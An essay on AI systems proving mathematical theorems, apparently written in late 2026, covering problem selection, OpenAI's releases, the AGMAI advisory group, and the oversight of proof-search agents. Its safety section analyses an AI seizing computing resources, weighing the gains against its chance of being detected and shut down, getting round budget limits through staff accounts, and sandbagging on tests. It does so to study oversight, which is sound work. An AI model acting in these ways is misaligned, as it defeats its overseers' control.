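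Weatherall and Wolfson answer that mathematicians usually believe a theorem because the ordinary proof convinces them, not because a formal proof exists. They add that formal systems fit ordinary proofs because logicians designed them to. This account of belief fit nearly all of mathematics when the paper appeared in February 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because the main reason to believe it is that several kernels have accepted the Lean code. Here formal correctness does supply the justification, as the Standard View holds.

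Defenders of correctness need not believe that mathematics consists of producing correct proofs. Avigad, one of the most prominent, regards justification as one of several things that mathematicians value, and is uncomfortable with the suggestion that AI for mathematics amounts to asking AI to prove theorems. Much of the philosophical dispute is therefore about two different questions, which the earlier formula V(S) × C(S, p) separates. C depends only on correctness, which cannot determine V, the worth of the result.

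### What each view implies for formal proof

At the congress in July, Tao said that mathematicians had never needed a complete list of their goals, because pursuing one usually helped with the others. An AI proof can now serve one goal and set back another, so the choice of goal affects how people should use a proof checker.

If understanding is the aim, formal proof can only be a guide rail. The formula also needs a change, because V(S) depends only on the statement, while one proof of a statement can teach more than another. The value has to be V(S, p), and the system should look for the highest

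V(S, p) × C(S, p).

If proof is the objective, the induction argument and the square of dots both score 1, so the system gets no extra reward for the picture. People can still set a fixed target for a single search, as they did for Cohen–Lenstra, but an accepted proof would then be the start of the work on that problem. V(S, p) is also hard to turn into a reward, because somebody has to find out what readers learn from the proof.

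A checker can be too strict for this aim even as a guide rail. If Weatherall and Wolfson are right about fruitful errors, a system that deletes every rejected attempt will lose some of its best ideas. A safer design keeps them in a separate record, marked as unproved. Cogentic does part of this by keeping a record of dead ends.

If settling questions is an aim in itself, formal proof can be the objective. An accepted proof of the intended statement is then a success as soon as it appears, whether a person or a machine found it. Nguyen defends a version of this view for people who think that mathematical truths exist independently of human minds and are worth discovering even when nobody can understand the proof. Someone can hold this view and also value understanding, as long as they don't require every proof to be understood before it counts as a success.

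An AI system is not much help to someone who wants to solve problems personally, whether it uses formal proofs as objectives or as guide rails. A checker that tests the person's own attempts is useful, but a system that finds the proof first takes away their chance to solve the problem.

Even if settling questions is an aim of mathematics, that aim doesn't determine which questions to settle. Litt observes that a computer could conjecture every mathematical statement in alphabetical order, but hardly anyone would want to know most of the answers.

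## Who chooses the problems

AI systems mostly work on questions that people chose, often long before the systems existed. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions when he died in 1996. By January 2026, people were increasingly using these questions to measure AI systems' progress, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*. A private foundation chose the Millennium Prize Problems, on which OpenAI set its agents to work, and offered a million dollars for solving each one.

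Governments influence the choice of problems by deciding which subjects get money and computing time. Japan has joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in science. In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, Hofer (2026) cites notes from a National Academies meeting saying that Japan joined "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area". Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, concludes that mathematics had no secure place in the programme until someone insisted on it. An anonymous reader replied that private funders such as the Simons Foundation and the trading firm XTX Markets also lead the field, and alleged, without giving evidence, that their backers have a stake in the AI boom.

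Individual mathematicians still choose problems, as Ernest Ryu did with the 1983 question about optimisation. In February 2026 a group of experts set ten research problems for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI had no part in choosing the problems, and everyone knew how many there were.

More often, a company picks the problems for testing its own models. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model in May when it found the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model had produced new results on old problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. A company that wants to show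 what its model can do needs problems that outsiders will recognise as hard, so a problem's age and fame matter a lot. According to Willison (2026), the ten problems in OpenAI's August announcement had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

AI systems have some influence over which problems are chosen. Some propose their own statements, and so choose targets within limits that people set. AI models also produced the ranking of 500 important open problems that Leech and colleagues used to judge OpenAI's October results. A company could use such a ranking to pick its next targets.

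### How a list steers a search

A ready-made list of problems saves developers the work of finding problems and arguing that they matter. Developers don't have to use any particular list, but when they do, the people who wrote it influence a search they otherwise have no part in.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose open problems for the list, and an editorial board judges whether they are notable enough, with "Moderately Interesting" as the lowest acceptable grade. A computer must also be able to check every solution. Epoch AI acknowledges that its first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because it found the most problems of this kind there. A laboratory that judges its models by the list will therefore give those two fields extra weight, although nobody decided that they matter more than the others.

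Contributors to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean, also have to decide exactly what each problem says. Suppose the question is how many of the numbers from 1 to n one can choose without including three that are equally spaced, such as 3, 5 and 7. For n = 9 the answer is five, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9. Mathematicians want to know how the answer grows as n increases, but a formal list needs a statement that a proof can settle. The contributor therefore has to propose a bound, perhaps that for every large n the answer is less than

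n / log n

or that it is less than

n / (log n)².

The second bound is stronger. A system that is rewarded for proving the first can stop there, even if its method would give the second with a little more work. If the contributor sets too strong a target, the system may prove nothing, even when it could have proved a slightly weaker statement.

A fixed list also makes failures visible. Epoch AI describes its list as a possible "denominator" for AI results, because impressive solutions alone don't show how many comparable problems AI systems can't solve. In August OpenAI announced ten results without a denominator, calling them "a selection" and putting the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Outsiders had no better estimate than a rumour, passed on by theHigherGeometer in September,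 that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten, which would be a success rate of 2%.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. The company was still discussing how to tell mathematicians about the results.

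On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and this time it also disclosed how many problems the model had tried. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing, so it produced a result for about 9.3% of them. Only 63% of those results are full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

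Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), citing Scientific American, reports that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. The average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes solution took at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

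If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. That is still cheap enough to change how a company chooses problems. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff had to decide which problem to give the agents, but at three hours per problem, they could try thousands and see which ones the model solved.

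Each of these attempts had a fixed target, so proof was the objective. The release as a whole was closer to a guide-rail search, because any of about 4,000 statements would have been acceptable and which ones appeared depended on what the model could do.

The most famous result, the partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page proof that did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI's repository. Leech and colleagues assume that it took far more than three hours of computing. The average therefore gives little idea of how much computing the best result required.

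By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew the three the day after the release because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. But some of the papers rely on each other, so an error in one could undermine another. For example, one 62-page proof concerns whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

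OpenAI's announcement includes statistics on the number of problems attempted but doesn't explain how the company picked them, so the success rate is hard to interpret. Leech and colleagues contrast this rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the earlier problems may have been easier. The same 372 results from a list of about 830 problems would also have given a rate of 45%.

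The overall rate also depends on the mix of problems. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 problems were relatively easy and the model made progress on 300 of them, while the other 3,000 were hard and it made progress on 72. The overall rate would be 9.3%, but the rate for hard problems would be only 2.4%. A mathematician who used the overall rate to estimate the model's chances on a hard problem would overestimate them almost fourfold.

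### The advisory group's recommendations

A week before the release, a group of mathematicians had asked for this kind of information. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and the probabilist Martin Hairer. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited the other members themselves. The members are not paid for this work. They offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but have no power over what a company does with the advice.

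Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's approach was a response to the Fields medallists' declaration. He adds that only the nine members take part in their discussions, that they have signed nothing beyond ordinary confidentiality that limits what they can say in public, and that the Institute for Advanced Study provides technical support. Hairer expected AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity, but he thought that mathematicians who had complained about how companies published their results could hardly refuse to say how to do it better. In a comment on the post, Jérôme Buzzi doubted that the advice would help, since companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had wanted to follow academic standards.

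These arrangements make the group independent in the ordinary sense, although its first task was to advise OpenAI on a release it had already decided to make. Hairer also concedes that nine people are not a representative sample of mathematicians. The group tried to make up for this with a survey about OpenAI's announcement, made without details, that it had many results. The survey drew over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes its recommendations as supported by "a clear plurality" of respondents. A plurality can be less than half, and people who answer such a survey may feel more strongly than those who don't.

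The recommendations appeared on 29 September. They begin with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which other researchers can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks applies. The more detailed recommendations cover papers that nobody understands yet.

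OpenAI writes that it drew on this advice for its release. The table compares the main recommendations with what the company did.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI declined and continues to do so |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | It published on 6 October, 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 |
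| Cite related ideas and write in the style of a normal paper | Avigad and colleagues find most of the papers impenetrable; OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and is looking at alternatives |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | It gave prompts and summaries for ten results and an average for the computing; its announcement calls the model only "an internal frontier model" |
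| Formalise proofs as far as possible | 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promises more |
| Explain how it chose the problems | The announcement gives no explanation |
| Report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | OpenAI gave the total number of attempts, about 4,000 |
| Fund work on understanding the results, and let independent institutions distribute the money | OpenAI promises to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, but its announcement does not mention who will decide |

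OpenAI had only a week to respond, which may excuse some of the gaps, since it could hardly have set up an independent repository in that time. But it already had the prompts, and AGMAI points out that language models can do much of the work of improving the papers.

OpenAI could have explained in a page or two how it chose the problems, and a list of the failures would have been even more useful. Naming the roughly 3,600 problems on which a strong model made no reported progress would provide a first map of the boundary between what AI can and can't solve, which Tao found missing.

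If a company publishes its list of problems only after running the model, readers may still doubt the list, because the company could have removed embarrassing failures. Publishing the list in advance would prevent this, but it might set off a race to solve the problems. A company could instead deposit the list with an outside body before running the model, and publish it with the results. First Proof and Epoch AI's list avoid this doubt because people outside the company choose the problems.

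### Who ought to choose

AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that only they can use. If they did, anyone with access to the released models could choose the targets. A number theorist would then have the same tools as an AI company, although the company could still afford more computing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubt whether they can build on the results without access to the model that produced them.

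OpenAI replied that it was "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models" so that it could develop scientific tools faster, and said it was working to release the model behind the October results. The two sides agree that mathematicians should eventually have the model, but disagree about whether the company may use it first. The order matters a great deal because a model can attempt 4,000 problems in a few weeks, so the company will already have solved the problems that the model solves most easily by the time mathematicians get access.

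The company could test its models on problems whose answers outsiders know but have not published, as in First Proof, without using up any open problems. Such tests would not show whether a model can solve a problem that no one has solved, and experts would have to keep supplying new ones. But they weaken the claim that a company has to run its models on thousands of open problems to evaluate them.

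The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release itself, saying in its statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, answered in *The Mathocalypse* with an imaginary exchange. In 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian clerk, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of unexpected formulas. Aaronson imagines Hardy writing back, "who asked *you* to prove all these bizarre new identities?"

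The argument for letting anyone choose which problems to work on is hard to rebut. Nobody owns an open problem, and mathematicians have never needed permission to work on one. People who publish a conjecture invite others to settle it. A rule that let the profession decide who could attempt a problem would also have kept out people like Ramanujan.

But Ramanujan mostly found identities that nobody else had been looking for, so he did not take problems away from anyone. OpenAI's model went through problems that other people had posed and, in some cases, were working on. Aaronson also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press the companies to behave better, and human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics. His argument supports a company's right to attempt any problem it likes, but it gives no reason to keep the choice of problems or the failures secret.

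Hofer starts from the opposite worry, that mathematicians will have too little say. If the people who run institutions believe that AI can do the mathematics, they may bring in mathematicians only to check results, formalise arguments or look after data, after others have set the goals. His answer is that "Mathematicians must lead mathematical AI." He asks learned societies such as the American Mathematical Society to set standards and take part in decisions. He also criticises colleagues who refuse to have anything to do with AI, because their refusal won't stop its development and will leave the decisions to companies, engineers and government agencies. (He used OpenAI's Codex to help draft the essay.)

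Hofer cites the Japanese condition as evidence that priorities can still be negotiated. It is a single example, taken from meeting notes, but AGMAI's experience also suggests that they can. Within a week of receiving AGMAI's advice, OpenAI published a count of attempted problems, which it had not done in August. The company yielded on disclosure but not on testing, which suggests that mathematicians can influence how companies report their searches more easily than which searches they run.

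Hofer doesn't say which mathematicians should lead. Mathematicians disagree about what mathematics is for, and someone who wants problems settled would choose different targets from someone who wants to understand a field. Epoch AI's editorial board is one way to handle this disagreement. Many people can propose problems, a small group grades them, and the grades are public enough for others to dispute.

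Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed similar questions at a summit on 22 and 23 October. The *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, recommends lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, "guided by the mathematics community", to ensure that people shape the direction of the subject. It does not specify who would choose the problems if the partners disagreed, and a company that owns the model and pays for the computing has the stronger position.

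The report is more specific about mathematicians' own incentives. It recommends that universities give credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions, and stop treating the first proof of a result as the main achievement, especially when AI tools can produce the proof with little effort. This would give more people a reason to pose good problems, which matters if AI systems use them up quickly. The report also suggests that departments could accept research statements that don't mention future plans, so that applicants don't have to reveal promising problems that someone else could give to an AI system.

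Credit matters to companies as well. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI, however, signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. A company that can put its name on a solution has a stronger reason to choose famous problems. That reason would be weaker if credit went only to people, including those who posed the problem or explained the solution, although the company would still get publicity.

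Avigad and colleagues, the seven Lean experts, would choose which mathematics to formalise by what mathematicians can do with the results, and they oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable mainly if people can reuse its parts, generalise them or find better definitions along the way. Kevin Buzzard, one of the seven, praised Anthropic's formal proof but is carrying on with his own, which follows a more modern argument.

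They apply the same test to new theorems. They single out OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on how densely the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, because both added to understanding and other mathematicians then built on them. In both cases the company that built the model also produced the result, so the test does not depend on who chose the problem. But the test is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure which of 4,000 problems will have a solution that others can use. A company choosing targets today will find it much easier to count how many are famous.

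## What an exact goal does and does not limit, and what overseers must check

The Riemann hypothesis featured in arguments about AI safety long before an AI system helped to prove it. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, people ask a machine for a proof, and it kills humanity by turning all the matter in the solar system into computronium, a hypothetical material that only computes. According to the entry, the idea may come from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

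The goal is exact, because a proof either settles the hypothesis or doesn't. But it doesn't limit the means, because a proof checker examines only the proof, not how it was produced. More computing makes a proof more likely, so a machine with no other goal will take all the resources it can get for computing, including the matter and energy that people need to live. The argument holds even without malice or a mistake in the formal statement.

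### Testing the argument

The statement is exact, but a system's aims can differ from its instructions. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more probable, and nobody writes down the aims that result. A trained system might give up after a day, try to please the person who asked, or pursue something its developers never noticed. Overseers, the people responsible for keeping a system under control, can use an exact statement to determine what counts as success, but not what the system will try to achieve.

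It is also true that the goal sets no limit on the means. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system's chance of finding a proof after r hours of computing is

1 − e^(−r/k)

where k is a million hours. The chance is 63% after one million hours, 99.3% after five million and 99.995% after ten million. It never reaches 100%, so a machine that maximises this number always wants more. Even an accepted proof might not satisfy it, since the checker could have a bug. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine that has to produce a million paperclips and can never be completely sure that it has counted them correctly.

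A price on computing changes the result. If each hour costs a fraction c of what the proof is worth, the machine maximises 1 − e^(−r/k) − cr, which is highest at

r = k × ln(1/(ck))

With c at one ten-millionth, the machine stops after about 2.3 million hours, when its chance of success reaches 90%. So an exact goal leads to unlimited demand for resources only if using them carries no penalty. But the penalty has to cover everything the machine could use. If it covers only computing on the machine's own account, the machine has a reason to use someone else's.

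More resources help a plain exhaustive search only slightly. With ten possible steps at each point, ten times the computing extends the search by one step, and a billion times extends it by nine. A machine whose goal is certainty might still take the extra computing, even for such a small gain.

Whether the machine gains by taking resources also depends on how likely people are to stop it. Suppose that seizing a data centre would raise the chance of a proof to 99%, but there is a 20% chance that people notice and shut the machine down first. The overall chance of a proof is then 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%, so the machine does better by breaking its limits if its chance within them is 5%, but not if it is 90%. The incentive to break the limits is therefore greatest when the machine is unlikely to find a proof within them or is good at avoiding detection.

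### The two attempts of 2026

Anthropic had Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis at least twice in 2026. Claude (2026), the paper from the first attempt, is dated 10 August and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the work.

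The letter announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the successful attempt. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

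The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where mathematicians had already proved a counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 1, which can be detected by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the argument needed a substitute. Alpöge and Claude looked at theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, each imitating one degree of multiplicity. Alpöge expected this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". If X is a million, the chain has a thousand lifts.

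The letter's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, when Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the generalized hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that Alpöge got the proof by patiently prompting an unreleased Anthropic model. According to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. It is also unclear what the system was allowed to do without asking, such as use the internet or start new jobs.

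The checking is better documented. The target was the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. They ran the proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with the check. This guards against a system tampering with the checking of its own work, but it does not cover what the system did while searching for the proof.

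### What a bounded run is evidence for

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes the run as evidence against the catastrophe story. Some writers on AI safety had feared that a system's abilities would spread to new areas while its good behaviour did not. Snider argues that Claude instead became a superhuman mathematician that people could leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks, and that it did not break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution or talk Alpöge into trying an easier problem. Snider also thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it gained broad independence in the real world, because such systems might help with safety research.

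Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, though the same process could produce uranium that is. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI itself. Williams thinks this could be right, but points out that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a system that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

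Yudkowsky and Snider are mostly talking about different things, Yudkowsky about what the system can do and Snider about how it behaved. Snider accepts that progress in AI research may now be fast. The run is weak evidence about behaviour. The machine in the thought experiment can seize resources and has no better way to succeed, but Claude had a mathematician guiding it, a company supplying the computing and a route that worked. The August attempt is a slightly better test, because Claude failed to reach its target and still returned a smaller result instead of escalating. But its permissions may not have allowed it to do anything else.

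Two runs are also very few. Even if both were clean, the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate each run has a 22% chance of being clean, and 0.22² is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, and we would still learn little from them about a much more capable system. A commenter on Snider's post, under the name Random Developer, makes the related objection that the only kind of good behaviour developers know how to train may fail the first time a superintelligent system has a strong reason to abandon it.

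The run shows that an AI system can pursue an exact and extremely difficult mathematical goal to the end without taking over anything, so the conclusion of the thought experiment is not inevitable. But Bostrom's argument was about a machine that maximises its chance of success without limit, and whether future systems will be like that remains open.

### Proof as a limit on actions

If the trouble is that an exact goal leaves the means open, developers could try to make the limits exact too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

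- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

This is close to proof as guide rail, with plans in place of theorems. Instead of a statement S, the system chooses a plan π, along with a proof p that π meets the specification, and looks for the highest

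V(π) × C("π meets the specification", p).

Suppose an AI system is searching for a proof on rented computers. The world model describes how each command affects the bill and the files, and the specification caps the bill at $1 million and allows changes only in the project's own folder. A plan for 500 jobs at $1,500 each costs $750,000 and passes. A plan for 900 such jobs costs $1.35 million, so it can't be proved to meet the specification, and the system may not carry it out. The same limits block plans that nobody thought to forbid, such as filling the solar system with computers.

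The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the folder automatically copies its contents to a public website and the world model leaves this out, the system can publish its files while the proof remains valid. The specification can also have gaps. If it limits only the system's own bill, the system might leave a note in the folder asking staff to run more jobs on their own accounts.

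The main objection to the framework is that writing the specification is the hard part. Even a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs only a few symbols, can contain mistakes, and no one knows how to write "do not harm people" in a language that a verifier can use. Supporters reply that a specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can forbid more than necessary, though this makes the system less useful. For narrow tasks, engineers often have suitable limits already, such as the range in which a power grid's frequency must stay. The world model can include several hypotheses, so that a plan has to be safe under each of them, and a monitor can stop the system when events don't fit any. The guarantee can also limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

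These replies are convincing for narrow systems but much less so for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. Mathematics is one of the easier cases because a proof search takes in a statement, returns a text, and can run on computers with no outside connection. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, read a stored copy of the internet. Overseers can therefore impose strict limits with little loss and without a formal model of the whole world.

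The British government's research agency ARIA began funding work on this idea in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. By late 2026, AI systems had made formal proofs much easier to produce, which helps with the verifier. Some checkers, such as con-leche, come with their own consistency proof. But a checker works in a world that people defined completely, and there has been no comparable advance in describing the physical world or human interests exactly.

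More mathematicians are now turning to AI safety in general. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September to give the subject a better theoretical foundation. Gowers has joined its scientific advisory panel. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. But Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save over eight million lives on average.

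### Oversight of a fixed target and of an open search

When proof is the objective, overseers can do much of their work before the search begins. They can audit the one formal statement, set a computing budget, decide which permissions the task needs, and require the search to end when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out. These limits help only if they stay in place. OpenAI's staff moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem and switched to a newer model while the search was under way. They may have had good reasons for both changes, but each made the search more powerful than it was at the start, so overseers should have to approve such changes separately.

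A system with a fixed target can still find other results. The August attempt produced a bound nobody had asked for, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem proved about 30,000 intermediate results. Overseers who approve only the target may miss an intermediate result that matters more than the target itself.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because a checker can confirm a success but can't show whether a system that failed had tried. Snider thinks that if Claude had said the Riemann hypothesis was beyond it, Alpöge would not have noticed anything wrong. Overseers can test for this by including a few problems they know the system can solve, though a system that recognises the test could pass it and still hold back elsewhere.

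In an open search, the system keeps choosing new targets. Suppose it proposes 10,000 statements a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 104 people working eight hours a day. One reviewer could read about 1% of them, and so would have about a 1% chance of seeing any particular harmful proposal. Overseers therefore need the system to narrow the list.

Barkeshli and colleagues give ten criteria for a system that makes mathematical discoveries on its own, and some of them would make such a system easier to oversee. The system should select a few of its proposals as particularly interesting and explain why, and independent criteria, including human evaluation, should confirm the choice. It should also be able to produce a research programme, which overseers could review before the system uses much computing power on it. But these are criteria for good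 mathematics, and some are less useful for safety. The system's reasons may be just numbers, such as how much a theorem shortens other proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues' acid test is that the system should never run out of discoveries, so the search has no natural end and overseers have to decide when to stop it for review.

Even reasons given in plain language may be incomplete. Anthropic published an annotated record of the work of one of Claude's sub-agents, apparently from the August attempt. It includes the files in which the agent did its visible thinking but omits the model's private reasoning, showing only how long each silent interval lasted. Claude also wrote the explanatory notes. Most of them cite a message that readers can check, so they are more useful than a bare summary. But overseers who want to know why a system chose a direction would still have to rely partly on the system's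 own account.

Overseers also have to audit the interest measure, because it determines which statements the system will propose. Reading the formula is not enough, since a reasonable formula can favour dangerous results. For example, a measure might reward a theorem for the number of later results that use it. A fast method for factoring numbers into primes would score highly, because many other calculations could use it, but it would also break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers. Overseers should therefore check the highest-scoring statements as well as a random sample, because a search moves towards high scores.

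### When a correct result does harm

Encryption often depends on problems that everyone believes are hard but nobody has proved hard. Multiplying 101 by 113 to get 11,413 is easy, but finding the two primes from their product takes longer. With much larger primes, the difference is enormous. One common form of encryption uses products with 617 digits, and someone who tried every possible factor in turn would have to go up to about 10³⁰⁸. Better methods exist, but no published method is fast enough to be practical on ordinary computers. If someone discovered a method that needed only d³ steps for a d-digit number, a 617-digit product would take about 235 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

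"There is a method that factors every d-digit number in at most d³ steps" could be written as a formal statement. If a system proved it by describing the method, the proof checker would accept the proof. C would be 1 whether the theorem was harmless or disastrous, so people have to consider the consequences when they choose the target.

Overseers may also have to consider each possible answer to a question separately, because one answer could be dangerous and they can't know in advance which one a system will find. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that the answer is no would leave encryption as it is. But a proof that the answer is yes could break most encryption if it supplies a fast method for solving these problems. Random Developer adds that such a method could also find every mathematical proof that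 is short enough to check.

The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was a fairly safe target as far as encryption was concerned. Attackers didn't need a proof, because a method that works if the hypothesis is true would have worked before anyone proved it. The danger was that the proof might contain a new technique useful for something else. The proof is 17 million lines long, so people will need some time to find out whether it does.

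Harmless and harmful targets can fall within the same subject. The Cohen–Lenstra result, which concerns an average over many class groups, doesn't help anyone attack encryption. But mathematicians have long known that a fast way to calculate the size of any one class group would give a fast way to factor large numbers. An overseer who approves "class groups" as a subject has therefore approved both targets. A system forbidden to work on factoring could also find a fast factoring method through class groups without mentioning encryption.

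Overseers also cannot safely approve a harmful target on the grounds that it looks too hard to reach. Mowshowitz reports that in July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that shortly before the announcement they expected it around 2035. Claude itself estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

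### What the companies have said and done

In its statement of 21 September, OpenAI wrote that mathematical discoveries may have many applications, which makes responsible development and deployment "important beyond mathematics itself". It also said it was working through questions about the broader deployment of such abilities. Rules for deployment are not enough, however, because a model can find a dangerous result in internal testing, before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

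OpenAI announced AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, in the same statement, but the group has a different task. It can recommend how to publish a result, but nobody has given it the job of deciding whether a model should look for one. *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the group would not be responsible for advising the company on the pace of its internal progress in mathematics.

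By then, OpenAI had already published an AI result in lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It was one of ten results published in August. A result in that field can strengthen or weaken confidence in a system, so the subject alone doesn't show that a target is harmful. After the October release, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were concerned about what further advances might uncover.

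In late November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that companies had found mathematics too dangerous to publish. On the same day, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) offered a reason to doubt that they were holding back breakthroughs in encryption. Within a week, the US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, but that the companies have not "cracked" encryption, as far as anyone outside them knows.

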